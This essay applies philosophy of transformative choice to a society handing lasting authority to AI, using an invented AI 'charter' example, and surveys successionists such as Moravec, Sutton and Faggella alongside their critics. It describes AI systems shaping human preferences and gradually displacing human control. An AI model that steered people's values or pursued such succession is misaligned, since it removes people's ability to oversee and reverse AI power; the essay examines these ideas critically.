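# Transformative experience and the choice of an AI-run future that would change our values

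## What is being chosen when control is handed to AI

A transformative choice changes the person who makes it, so that she later judges the result by different preferences from those that guided her decision. Becoming a parent is the standard example. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in 2006, and L. A. Paul, in 2014, argued that the ordinary theory of rational choice cannot settle such choices. A society may face the same kind of choice if it considers a handover, which means giving AI systems, in one act or many small ones, lasting authority over decisions that people now make collectively. Life under AI control could change what people care about, and they would then judge the handover by values that it had shaped.

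The charter example, an invented case, illustrates the difficulty numerically. A country is offered a charter that would give its government to an AI system. Its people care about self-rule and about comfort and security, and they score each from 0 to 10. The predecessors, who must decide, give self-rule a weight of 0.7 and comfort a weight of 0.3. The successors, who would grow up under the charter, would reverse these weights.

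| | Self-rule | Comfort and security | Total with the predecessors' weights | Total with the successors' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying as it is | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| The charter | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Each total is a weighted sum. For a predecessor, staying comes to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, and the charter to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. The two groups agree on what the charter would bring and differ only in how much weight they give each thing. The options tie when self-rule has a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 would therefore reverse the result, so growing up under the charter need not change anyone's values drastically. If staying leaves the weights unchanged, the country will approve of whichever option it takes.

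### What the scores measure

Preferences, values and well-being are easy to confuse here. A preference is a ranking of options. Someone prefers staying to the charter if she would choose staying when she could have either. A value is something she thinks is worth caring about, such as self-rule, and it usually gives her a reason for the preference. But a woman who values self-rule above everything else in politics might still prefer the charter and vote for it because it would pay for her mother's care. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Some identify it with getting what one prefers, some with pleasure, and others with a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit a person whether or not she wants them.

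The totals in the charter example express preferences, and the weights represent values. Neither measures well-being, unless well-being consists of satisfying preferences. The figures alone don't show whether a successor who scores the charter at 6.9 lives better or worse than a predecessor who scores the old order at 6.8.

Decision theory turns preferences into advice by way of expected utility. A utility is a number that expresses how strongly the chooser prefers an outcome. If an option A can lead to several outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, its expected utility is

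EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and the theory recommends the option for which this sum is highest. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* is a bet of $100 on a football team that has an even chance of winning, at odds that pay $105. With dollars in place of utilities, the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5. Not betting is worth 0, so a person who follows the rule bets. A more cautious rule, maximin, tells her to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and she keeps her money. Either way she needs to know what the outcomes are worth to her before she can start. (The charter example leaves probabilities out by treating every outcome as certain.)

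The formula uses only one set of utilities, the chooser's own at the time of choosing. This causes no problem for most decisions. OUPblog's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* gives the example of a weekly grocery list. Prices and stock change, but the shopper's tastes stay roughly the same from week to week. The theory can even handle a change of taste that she foresees, as long as her present utilities cover it. For example, she can now assign a low utility to a future in which she enjoys what she currently despises. But the formula has no place for a second set of utilities that could also legitimately be used to judge the outcome. In the charter example, the utilities could be the predecessors' or the successors', and the recommendation depends entirely on which are used.

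### Forms of handover

Ways of handing control to AI differ considerably in how much control people lose and how easily they could regain it.

In the mildest case, people rely on AI advice but still make every decision themselves. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects work to consist more and more of accepting suggestions from reliable and charming assistants. This amounts to a handover if people can no longer refuse those suggestions. A minister who signs whatever the system proposes, and no longer knows how to draft an alternative, has authority only in law.

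Delegation goes further because the system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one. A public body lets a system decide a class of cases, such as benefit claims, within limits that people set and under authority they can withdraw. Someone outside the system still decides its purpose.

With AI-run institutions, that outside position shrinks or disappears. This includes the charter, since the AI system would be the government. The fullest early picture of such a society is in *The Age of Robots* (1993), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which described companies without human staff whose taxes would pay every citizen a pension from birth. Humans would keep the vote and deny it to machines, and they would write corporate law into the companies' motives so that the companies would not want to cheat. Yet Moravec also expected the companies, as they competed for customers, to build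 ever more accurate models of human psychology and to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He added that the relationship would shape humans too. One can readily infer from his account that the voters in charge of the machines would vote on preferences that the machines had helped to form. A country could therefore refuse the charter, keep its elections and still end up with the successors' weights.

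Duvenaud has a more economic reason to doubt that formal control would last. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he described liberal democracy as a historical aberration that arose because states needed educated and free citizens in order to compete. An economy that runs on AI removes that need. He thinks that even if every AI system faithfully did what its owner wanted, competition between the owners would still push them all to give up more control.

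In the most extreme form of handover, humans are replaced, either by going extinct or by gradually changing into something else. This changes the problem because no human successors would remain to judge the handover. AI systems would be the later judges, if they have preferences that count.

A country could end up with one of these without comparing the options or voting on a charter. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile by Charles Platt, Moravec described how he thought robots would become able to do every job better than people. Platt explained that, in a company, automation would take over the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management.

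### Advocates and critics

Most people who defend AI assistance or delegation want AI to remain a tool. A smaller group, whom critics and some members call successionists, welcomes AI replacing humans. Moravec was among the first. In his 1988 book, he foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he meant this as good news. By 1993 he was using the phrase "worthy successor".

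Under Moravec's plan, Earth would stay a protected place for more or less ordinary humans, and anyone who wanted to grow beyond human limits would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave. As a compromise, he suggested that voters might let a person split into two copies, one modified to prefer staying and a bolder one that emigrates. Both copies would be content. But the first copy's contentment would not be evidence that staying was the better choice, because the modification would make it content whatever life on Earth was like.

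Platt reported that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's 1988 book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice described its ideas as "horrific". Platt's own objection was more practical: if robot companies need a second set of rules to catch those that break the first, the arrangement looks unstable. Moravec agreed that it was, and said that everything would depend on how people set it up.

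The best-known living advocate of AI succession is Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or consensus directs humanity as a whole, that researchers will find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he asks his audience to embrace succession with courage and pride.

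Even if all four steps hold, they establish where power will go but not whether that is good. Sutton granted this to Patel, saying that some possible successions are bad and that whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers feels to him like a choice. Patel accepted the four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that future Nazis would be human too, and nobody would happily hand them power on grounds of kinship. Sutton replied that people should not feel entitled to the future, that children have always come up with values their parents find strange, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. The last condition is hard to reconcile with his other claims. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes earlier remarks in which he says we should not resist succession at all, and an inevitable change is voluntary only in the sense that people may go along with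 it gladly. The successors in the charter example also cannot volunteer for the charter, because they do not exist when the country decides.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made the idea into a programme called "Worthy Successor", with a series of interviews and, in 2025, symposia. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* is his interview with Sutton. (The successor here is the machine, whereas the successors in the charter example are people.) The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the New York symposium in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella argued there that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity now carries it as a torch carries a flame. If AI could carry it further, and could have experiences of a value that humans cannot imagine, then loyalty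 to one species seems parochial to him. He also thinks some successions should be avoided, and he discussed these with the writer Robert Wright in January 2026 for *AI After Us*.

Samuel describes a worthy successor as an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. It matters a great deal when we have this preference. If we must have it before the handover, the predecessors in the charter example have already refused a much milder offer. If we can come to have it afterwards, a system could become worthy by producing people who want to be replaced.

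Samuel's own objection is that value is always value to someone. She argues that there is no cosmic standpoint from which value is assigned, so the claim that a more valuable species may take our place invites the question "more valuable to whom?", and humans are valuable to humans. This objection works well against Faggella's torch, which requires value to exist independently of any valuer. It is weaker against the charter, because the successors there are human and the charter is valuable to them. Samuel also admits that "human" has never been a fixed category and that classical humanism gives little help in deciding which changes to accept. On the podcast *The Gray Area* with Sean Illing, she compared successionism to older religious hopes of salvation. The comparison may explain successionism's appeal, but it does not affect the argument for it.

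Another objection to succession needs no theory of value. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans count. It opposes succession out of a preference for one's own kind, comparable to the preference for one's own family. This objection openly rests on a preference held before the change in values. The charter example leaves unsettled how much authority such a preference has over people who will not share it.

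It is uncertain how many people hold successionist views. Vox reported that the New York meeting drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US AI policy, and Samuel concluded that the view is no longer fringe. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should stay a tool.

### Two separate difficulties

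Suppose everyone in the country keeps the predecessors' weights for good, 0.7 for self-rule and 0.3 for comfort. The country may still not know what scores to give the charter, since no one has lived under such a government. Even a perfect 10 for comfort would lift the charter only to 4.4, far short of the 6.8 for staying. But an error about self-rule could change the answer, because the charter overtakes staying if its true score there is above about 5.9. This is the difficulty of missing information, and Paul argues that for some experiences no one can remove it in advance, because their value depends on what they are like to live through.

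Now suppose the scores in the row are exactly right. The predecessors still score the charter at 4.1 and the successors at 6.9, and further study would not bring them closer, because they do not disagree about any fact. This is the difficulty of changing preferences, which led Ullmann-Margalit to deny that people can make such choices rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the two difficulties as distinct challenges to decision theory, with different replies to each. Its main example is parenthood, where one person lives through the change. Applying either difficulty to a country is an inference, and a country adds a complication, because many of the people who later judge the charter will not be the ones who chose it.

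The two difficulties also make each other harder to resolve. To get the missing information, a cautious country might send observers to ask people in a neighbouring country that adopted a charter a generation ago. The neighbours could report accurately on how they live, but they would judge whether the change was worth it using their own weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

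## Can the value of an unfamiliar future be known in advance?

Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, can read any number of descriptions and still not know how it tastes. L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, above all what the experience is like. A wrong guess about a fruit matters little, but Paul argues that many of life's largest decisions also lead to such experiences, and that a person who wants to choose based on what her future would be like then lacks the information she needs.

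In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul explains why descriptions are not enough to convey an unfamiliar experience. Someone describing the sky to a person who has never seen colour would have to do so without colour words, and metaphors help only listeners who have had similar experiences. She thinks the same is true of complex experiences such as being in love, which blend emotion with beliefs and desires.

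In Paul's best-known example, Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. You have prepared by touring Romanian castles and talking to his followers. A friend who has already accepted says that you will be very happy, but that you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one. In Paul's 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, the vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, which removes most of the moral objection and leaves the question of what the life would be like.

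Paul's realistic example is a person deciding whether to become a parent. She is able to have a child, has enough money and a willing partner, and only has to decide whether she wants to. She may know how likely she is to feel joy or stress, but she cannot know what it will be like to care about this child more than about herself.

The philosopher Jane Friedman reconstructs the reasoning in nine steps in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015). A shorter version has six:

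1. A rational chooser compares her options by the value of their outcomes, and she has evidence for those values.
2. In many big personal decisions, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live through it. Paul calls this part subjective value.
3. The chooser finds the subjective value of an outcome by imagining herself in it.
4. She can imagine it well enough only if she has had an experience of that kind before.
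5. Some options lead to experiences of a kind she has never had.
6. She therefore cannot find the value of those options, and cannot choose rationally by comparing them with the others.

### Where the calculation stops

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, shows the gap with a decision about adoption. Suppose that 12 percent of applications to adopt succeed. To make the sum concrete, let not applying be worth 0 and a rejected application −1. Then

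EU(applying) = 0.12 × U(parenthood) + 0.88 × (−1)

The applicant knows both probabilities and how much a rejection would hurt. The only value she doesn't know is U(parenthood), the utility of being a parent. She should apply if it is above about 7.3 and not if it is below. According to Paul, she cannot find out whether it is above or below that number until she has a child.

Someone deciding whether to have a child can consider what she already knows, such as her finances and her moral views about having children. Paul argues that the unknown part of the value could be large enough, in either direction, to outweigh all of this. Villiger (2024), in his survey *Transformative Experience*, reports that several philosophers reject this argument and that he defends it. The argument matters a good deal for a handover to AI, because most of what people can check beforehand has nothing to do with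 how life would feel.

The argument also depends on how one understands decision theory. Many theorists treat utilities as just a summary of the preferences a person already has. If she prefers applying, her utilities are whatever numbers fit that preference, so none can be missing. Others ask only whether the chosen option had the highest expected utility, however the person arrived at it. Pettigrew points out that, on this view, someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have taken one is fully rational, provided that taking it was the best option. Paul's difficulty arises only for people who want to work out what to do from their own values and to choose for that reason.

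Friedman concludes that the difficulty comes from Paul's added requirement that preferences rest on evidence of a particular kind, not from decision theory itself. She is probably right about the source, but a government considering a charter can't escape the difficulty by adopting a less strict theory. It has to give its citizens reasons before it signs, and a preference inferred only from the signing can't be one of them.

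### Probabilities for an unknown value

The most common reply to Paul is that an unknown value can be treated like any other uncertainty. A farmer who does not know whether it will rain assigns a probability to rain. Similarly, a person who does not know how much she will value a new life can assign probabilities to the values it might have. Pettigrew defends this reply, as do Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*.

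Suppose the new life may be worth 9 with probability 0.4 or 2 with probability 0.6. Its expected value is

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8

She should keep her present life if it is worth 5 and change if it is worth 4. She can make this calculation without knowing what the new life is like. She needs only a view about how much she would value it, and the possible answers are just numbers, as Pettigrew notes in an earlier paper, *Transformative experience and decision theory*. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (Bykvist 2019) compares this to buying wine without tasting it. A sensible buyer asks connoisseurs who know what she tends to enjoy, and if they disagree, she gives more credence to the ones she trusts more.

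I think this answers the claim that the calculation cannot begin. However, it makes the decision depend on the probabilities, and sometimes a small difference in them changes the decision. If the chance of the good outcome is p, the new life has an expected value of 2 + 7p, which is more than a present life worth 5 when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A chooser should therefore refuse if she puts the chance at 0.40 but accept if she puts it at 0.45, and she needs some basis for choosing between these figures.

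Pettigrew suggests using other people's testimony to estimate the value of an unfamiliar experience. He imagines that 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. Someone who takes these shares as her own probabilities, and is sure that her application to become a parent will succeed, gets an expected value of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, she should not apply.

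But the result depends on which parents she asks. Suppose that among adoptive parents with a family network like hers, only 15 percent are in the unhappy group and 75 percent are in the middle group. The expected value becomes 1 + 2.25 − 1.8 = 1.45, and now she should apply. Pettigrew sets out and rejects an objection that the philosopher Sarah Moss bases on this problem. In Moss's view, probabilities can give someone a reason to act only if they amount to knowledge. She holds that general statistics about parents don't amount to knowledge when the stakes are high, because the applicant can't rule out that parents more like her feel quite differently.

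Pettigrew replies with the case of a doctor whose treatment cured 98 percent of patients in trials and left 2 percent much worse. The doctor cannot rule out that her own patient belongs to some group with different odds. If Moss is right, she has the same problem as the applicant, so the problem is not specific to new experiences, contrary to what Paul thinks. This is a fair reply about what is distinctive in Paul's argument, but the choice of comparison group matters just as much, and both the doctor and the applicant at least have groups to choose from.

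Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that resemblance to familiar experiences can also give us partial knowledge of what a new experience is like, and that this is often enough to assign rational probabilities to how desirable we would find it. Paul moved some way towards this position in the afterword to *Transformative Experience*, where, as Bykvist points out in his 2015 review, she allows that only some features of an experience may matter to its value. Bykvist suggests that a person who has gone without sleep, and has loved and looked after someone vulnerable, may already know enough about parenthood to roughly estimate its value.

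### Choosing by other people's reports

Paul accepts that people can form probabilities from testimony and sometimes choose rationally on that basis, but she objects that the choice would not be authentic. If I decide whether to have a child by looking up how others have rated parenthood, I leave out my own point of view on my own life. She warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of by personal deliberation. She proposes choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be.

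In her book, Paul gives the example of Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one simply because research suggests she would be better off childless. Paul finds this bizarre and thinks Sally has given up her autonomy. Bykvist disagrees, arguing that if Sally wanted a child because she expected to be happy, and then learns that she probably would not be, she serves her own aim by changing her mind. She would surrender her autonomy only if she had no view of her own and obeyed a social scientist who had one.

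Pettigrew makes a similar point with an imaginary survey in which 70 percent of respondents assign parenthood a high utility. With no other evidence, he would give himself a 70 percent chance of doing the same. He uses the survey as evidence about himself, so he would abandon that figure if he learned that the respondents' tastes differed drastically from his in every other area of life. Someone who was merely following the majority would have no reason to do so.

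I think Pettigrew and Bykvist have the stronger argument, partly because Paul makes exceptions that are hard to limit. Villiger reports that, on Paul's view, a person can authentically refuse heroin without having tried it, if the scientific evidence is accurate enough, and can authentically refuse to swim among sharks without imagining the result. Friedman asks why the shark case should be an exception. Someone might feel ecstasy while being mauled, but nobody takes that possibility seriously, and she sees no reason to give more weight to similar doubts about parenthood. Khan (2021), in *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, goes further and argues that Paul's definition of authenticity undermines her argument.

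The original problem may remain for people whom Bykvist and Stefánsson call texture fetishists. For such a person, the value of an outcome depends very heavily on the exact texture of experiencing it, apart from whether he would find it pleasant or like it. Bykvist imagines a texture fetishist who consults a crystal ball about becoming a father. It shows him how happy and wealthy he will be, what will happen to his career and how happy the child will be. He still can't decide, because he doesn't know precisely what fatherhood will feel like. Reports from contented fathers don't help him either, since he isn't asking whether he would be content. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that rationality doesn't require anyone to become one.

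The crystal ball would probably satisfy most people who say they want to know what a new life would be like. For them, the practical question is how well anyone can predict what it would show.

### How well people predict their own reactions

Experiments suggest that other people's reports can be a better guide than imagination to how an experience will feel. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had female students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time magazine, each woman first received either the man's photograph and a short profile or only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her date with the same man. The women who received only the rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, with 88 participants, found the same for reactions to being evaluated by peers.

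The first experiment was small. The published abstract gives 25 participants, while Time counted 33 women, perhaps because some of them only supplied ratings. In both experiments, participants and outside judges wrongly expected the information about the event to be more useful. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the gain from asking someone with experience at 30 to 60 percent and applied it to choosing an eight-day cruise.

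These results support Pettigrew's use of testimony over Paul's reliance on imagination, but only under favourable conditions. Both women were students at the same university and met the same man in the same study, and a five-minute date does not change what anyone cares about. By contrast, a parent who reports on parenthood, or a vampire who reports on being a vampire, judges the experience using preferences that it has changed.

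A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), cited by Villiger, found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than about familiar ones. This weakens Paul's claim that transformative choices have a special problem, but it does not show that the forecasts are good. Healthy people asked to imagine having a serious condition, such as paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer, consistently predict lower well-being than people with the condition report. Healthy people who make medical decisions by imagination could therefore reject lives that they would value. However, illness may also have changed what the patients expect of a life, so it is unclear how much weight their ratings deserve.

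Predicting one's own future values may be harder still. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported data from more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked people how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, or how much they expected these to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they expected in the future. In one study, people said they would pay about $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only about $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

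The gap could exist without any illusion, however. Some of it could come from memory, if people exaggerate how different they used to be. Some could arise because a single forecast averages possible rises and falls. Suppose a woman's interest in politics is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points over a decade. Her best single forecast is no change, even though she is certain to change by 2 points. A survey would record her as having underestimated her future change, although she made no mistake. It is safer to conclude that a forecast of "about the same as now" gives little information about how far someone's values will move. This matters for the charter example, where a moderate shift in the weights is enough to reverse the result.

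### A future that nobody has lived through

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) extend Paul's argument to human enhancement in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*. They argue that it may be impossible to choose some radical enhancements of the human mind rationally. They reason that a rational choice requires sufficient relevant information, but some enhancements would be transformative, and a person cannot get that information about them until she has made the change.

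They illustrate what counts as relevant with a game show. A contestant must choose between an orange, fluffy box that makes a vague noise and a shiny purple one that makes a loud noise, and she wants the one with more money in it. These facts about the boxes don't help her choose, but she can choose at once if the host tells her that purple boxes on the show always hold the larger prize. Applying this to a handover is an inference, though a natural one. Citizens might learn from a truthful brochure about the charter that offices will never close and that every letter will be answered within a minute. They would then know a good deal about how the new system would operate, but to judge how good that future would be, they would need something like the host's remark, in this case a record of how earlier handovers turned out.

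No real society has lived under an AI government, so none can report on what it is like. The neighbouring country that adopted a charter a generation ago was hypothetical. The experimental evidence in favour of testimony is therefore little help here, because the women in the speed-dating study had someone to ask. People do have experience of relying on AI advice, but under institutions that humans still control.

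Experiences that resemble life in an AI-run future provide somewhat more evidence of what it would be like. Many people have been cared for in hospital by staff whose decisions they could not understand, and almost everyone has been a child in a household run by others. These experiences give people some idea of how it feels to be comfortable without being in control. But hospital stays and childhood both end, and the people in charge are human.

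The probabilities for a handover will therefore be vague. Suppose a country can say only that the chance of life under the charter being worth 9 rather than 2 is between 0.2 and 0.7. The expected value of that life is then between 3.4 and 6.9. If present life is worth 5, the charter might be better or worse. Pettigrew describes two kinds of rule for such cases. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so the country may accept or refuse the charter. A strict rule allows only an option that is best under every probability in the range, so it allows neither. In this example, assigning probabilities to the unknown value describes the country's ignorance accurately but doesn't settle what it should do.

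The list of things to score may also be incomplete. Bykvist connects Paul's work to research on what economists call awareness of unawareness, in which a decision-maker knows that an option could have important consequences she cannot yet grasp, perhaps because she lacks the concepts. The charter example scores only self-rule and comfort, but life under the charter could contain goods or harms that fit neither category. These could include the experiences Faggella hopes for, whose value humans cannot imagine, or a kind of unhappiness that nobody has yet felt.

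Paul's objection about authenticity is much weaker when a country is choosing. A woman who lets a survey decide whether she has a child may seem to be avoiding a decision that is hers to make, but a health ministry would be negligent if it ignored surveys and relied on the minister's attempt to imagine being a patient. Lyreskog and McKeown distinguish what is rational for a person, given her own values, from what is rational for a society. Still, they think that if the people who would undergo an enhancement cannot rationally choose it for themselves, there is reason to doubt that society should want it. The same doubt applies to handing control to AI, because citizens would have to live the resulting life as well as vote on it.

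Much of what is at stake in a handover does not depend on what life would feel like. Bykvist makes this point about individual choices. A person can consider that a war may be unjust, or that a child may have a large carbon footprint, without knowing what it is like to be a soldier or a parent. For a handover, the corresponding questions are whether people would survive, what rights they would keep and whether they could take power back. A lawyer can read a draft charter to see whether citizens may dismiss the system and whether a court may overrule it. Whether the system would obey the court is much harder to establish, but that is a question about its behaviour, which engineers can test without knowing how it feels to be governed by a machine.

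Paul would reply that the unknown part of the value might still outweigh all this. Comfort can't make up the difference in the charter example, since even a perfect comfort score leaves the charter well behind for the predecessors. An unimagined good outside both columns would have to add more than 2.7 points to close the gap. A good worth 20 points with a probability of 0.2 would be enough, since it would add 4 points in expectation. But an unimagined harm of the same size and probability would cancel it. Without evidence that the good is likelier than the harm, the country has no reason to count only the good, so it has to compare the options using the columns it can fill in.

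People can reject some outcomes without this calculation. They can refuse a handover that would kill everyone, just as they can refuse a shark bite without having experienced one. The power to reverse the handover matters for a different reason. If living under the charter is the only way to learn what it is like, a country must still be able to withdraw afterward, say after ten years, to act on what it has learned.

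## When a choice changes the preferences that judge it

After ten years under the charter, the country would know what life under it is like. But those years might also change how much its citizens care about self-rule. If they came to give self-rule a weight of 0.3, they would vote to keep the charter, even though their predecessors, given the same information, would have voted to leave.

Even a perfect forecast would not prevent this. Suppose the country could look into Bykvist's crystal ball before deciding and see everything about both futures, including how each would feel and what people in each would want. Seeing this might change the predecessors' minds. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) considers a bachelor who wants to marry but learns that he would not want to be married once he was. He may well lose interest, but only if he wants marriage on condition that he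 will go on wanting it. Ideals do not come with that condition. Someone who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which he has become dishonest and stopped caring about honesty.

People can value self-rule in either way. A predecessor who wants it only while people feel the need for it has no complaint against a charter whose citizens never miss it. The crystal ball does not weaken the objection of a predecessor who thinks adults ought to govern themselves, and he may see the successors' indifference as part of the loss.

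### Opting and the rationality base

In the mid-1980s Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Her small decisions are those between options that a person values equally, such as identical sweets in a bowl, where she has no reason to take one rather than another. The large decisions she called opting. As Ullmann-Margalit describes it in *Opting*, such a decision has four marks:

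1. It is likely to transform the chooser's core beliefs and desires, and to do so abruptly.
2. It is irrevocable, because going back would be impossible or would cost far too much.
3. The chooser is aware of this. She believes that she has a genuine choice between viable options, and that it will change her core and cannot be undone.
4. The rejected option stays in her mind, and she may measure the success of her life against it.

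Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a young person talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist. She calls a case converting if the person lacks the sense of having a choice, and drifting if the person never sees that the decision is a big one.

Ullmann-Margalit limited her account to personal decisions and set aside those that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Applying her account to the charter is therefore an inference, and the fit is imperfect. A charter that the country could never leave might have the first three marks. The fourth is doubtful, because the successors would not have rejected anything themselves and might seldom think about the old order.

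On the usual account, an act is rational if it is the best way to satisfy a person's desires, given their beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit calls those beliefs and desires the person's rationality base. Opting replaces one base with another, and she distinguishes three levels at which a base can change.

The general principles of rationality, such as the rule to maximise expected utility, are at the top level. She compares a change in these principles to a scientific revolution as Thomas Kuhn described it, in which scientists may replace both their theories and their standards for judging theories.

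At the bottom are the particular probabilities and utilities that a person feeds into the rule. These change all the time, often in a way that she can calculate. Suppose an emigrant thinks he has a 0.8 chance of finding work if he learns the local language and a 0.2 chance if he doesn't. At first he gives himself an even chance of learning it, so his chance of finding work is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A good first month of lessons raises his chance of learning the language to 0.7. By a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, his chance of finding work becomes

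0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

One new estimate has changed another, but the structure connecting them, the 0.8 and the 0.2, is the same as before.

The middle level concerns how a person organises her experience and comes to assign probabilities and utilities. Ullmann-Margalit places opting at this level and likens the change to a gestalt switch, in which the same drawing suddenly looks like something else. So many of the person's beliefs and desires change together that she cannot work out the new ones from the old, and she begins to notice different things and to count different things as evidence. This is more than a bottom-level change, but it need not reach the top level, because she can follow the same principles of rationality before and after. Neither her earlier nor her later self, then, need be making a reasoning mistake that the other could point out.

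Ullmann-Margalit then asks how anyone can choose rationally between options that each bring an unknown rationality base, when the chooser can reason only from within "the prison of his present rationality base". The question combines two problems. The first is that the new base is unknown, which resembles Paul's difficulty and would be solved by the crystal ball. The second is that there are two bases, and this problem arises even without ignorance or a gestalt switch. In the charter example, the change of weights occurs at the bottom level and everyone can foresee it, yet the two groups still reach opposite conclusions. When the emigrant revises his estimate, his earlier self has good reason to defer to his later self, who knows more. The citizen's earlier self lacks that reason, because a change of weights doesn't by itself give her any new knowledge.

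Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational, since a person can act irrationally only where a rational way to act exists. She separates three standards for a choice, which can be optimal, reasonable or merely not mad. A person who opts cannot choose optimally, because "optimal" means best relative to one set of beliefs and desires, and opting involves more than one. But someone who gathers the facts, thinks about how she would change and then follows her present desires has done as well as anyone could, and is certainly not mad. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether such a person can also choose reasonably, but she thinks it reasonable to break a big decision into small, reversible steps where possible.

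Her later paper, *Big Decisions* (2006), quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends tossing a coin when you cannot make up your mind. While the coin is in the air, you will suddenly know what you are hoping for, so you need not obey it. This is good advice for someone unsure what she wants, but the hope she discovers belongs to her present rationality base, so the coin cannot help her decide whether to rely on that base in making the choice.

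### The man who feared becoming boring

A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who avoided having children because he feared becoming the "boring type", as his friends had after having children. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy.

Better information might not have helped him, since he was right about how he would change. He may not have expected to be happy about it, but if he had known, he might have thought being content with such a life was the worst part.

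Higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, settle only some conflicts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a smoker named Ted in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017). Ted wishes he had never started smoking but has been unable to quit. When the government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, he quits and is glad. Although he craved cigarettes, he disapproved of smoking both before and after he quit, so he can judge the change by a higher-order preference that stayed the same.

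The new father had no such fixed point, because his higher-order preference changed along with the others. Before the child was born, he preferred not to have a parent's preferences, and afterwards he had them and approved of having them. Appealing to a still higher-order preference would help only if that one had stayed the same. Ullmann-Margalit asks how to judge whether he chose rightly, then asks "Who is asking?" and on whose behalf anyone could answer.

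### Four kinds of case

Whether a change of preferences causes this trouble depends on how people would rank the options after staying as they are and how they would rank them after changing. If staying leaves their earlier preferences intact, there are four possible cases. The last column of the table gives weights for self-rule that would put the charter in each case, with its scores unchanged. Anyone whose weight for self-rule is below about 0.45 prefers the charter.

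| | Those who stay prefer | Those who change prefer | A personal example | Weight of self-rule after staying, and after the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of preferences favour the change | Changing | Changing | Ted gives up smoking | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Both oppose it | Staying | Staying | A city-dweller who would hate farming becomes a farmer and hates it | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| Each option is self-endorsing | Staying | Changing | A man who dreads becoming a boring parent becomes one and is happy | 0.7 and 0.3 |
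| Each option is regretted by those it forms | Changing | Staying | A bachelor wants to marry, but as a husband would rather be single | 0.4 and 0.6 |

An option is self-endorsing if the preferences it produces will favour it. Bykvist's example is a philosopher who can either take a post at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. The country's choice has the same structure, except that one of its options is to carry on as before, while both of the philosopher's options are new lives.

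In the last class, each option leads to regret. In Bykvist's example, a husband adopts perfectionist ideas about marriage and finds that his own falls short, while a man who stays single keeps less exacting standards and wishes he were married. Similarly, people who govern themselves might tire of meetings and elections and long for a charter, while people under a charter might long to govern themselves.

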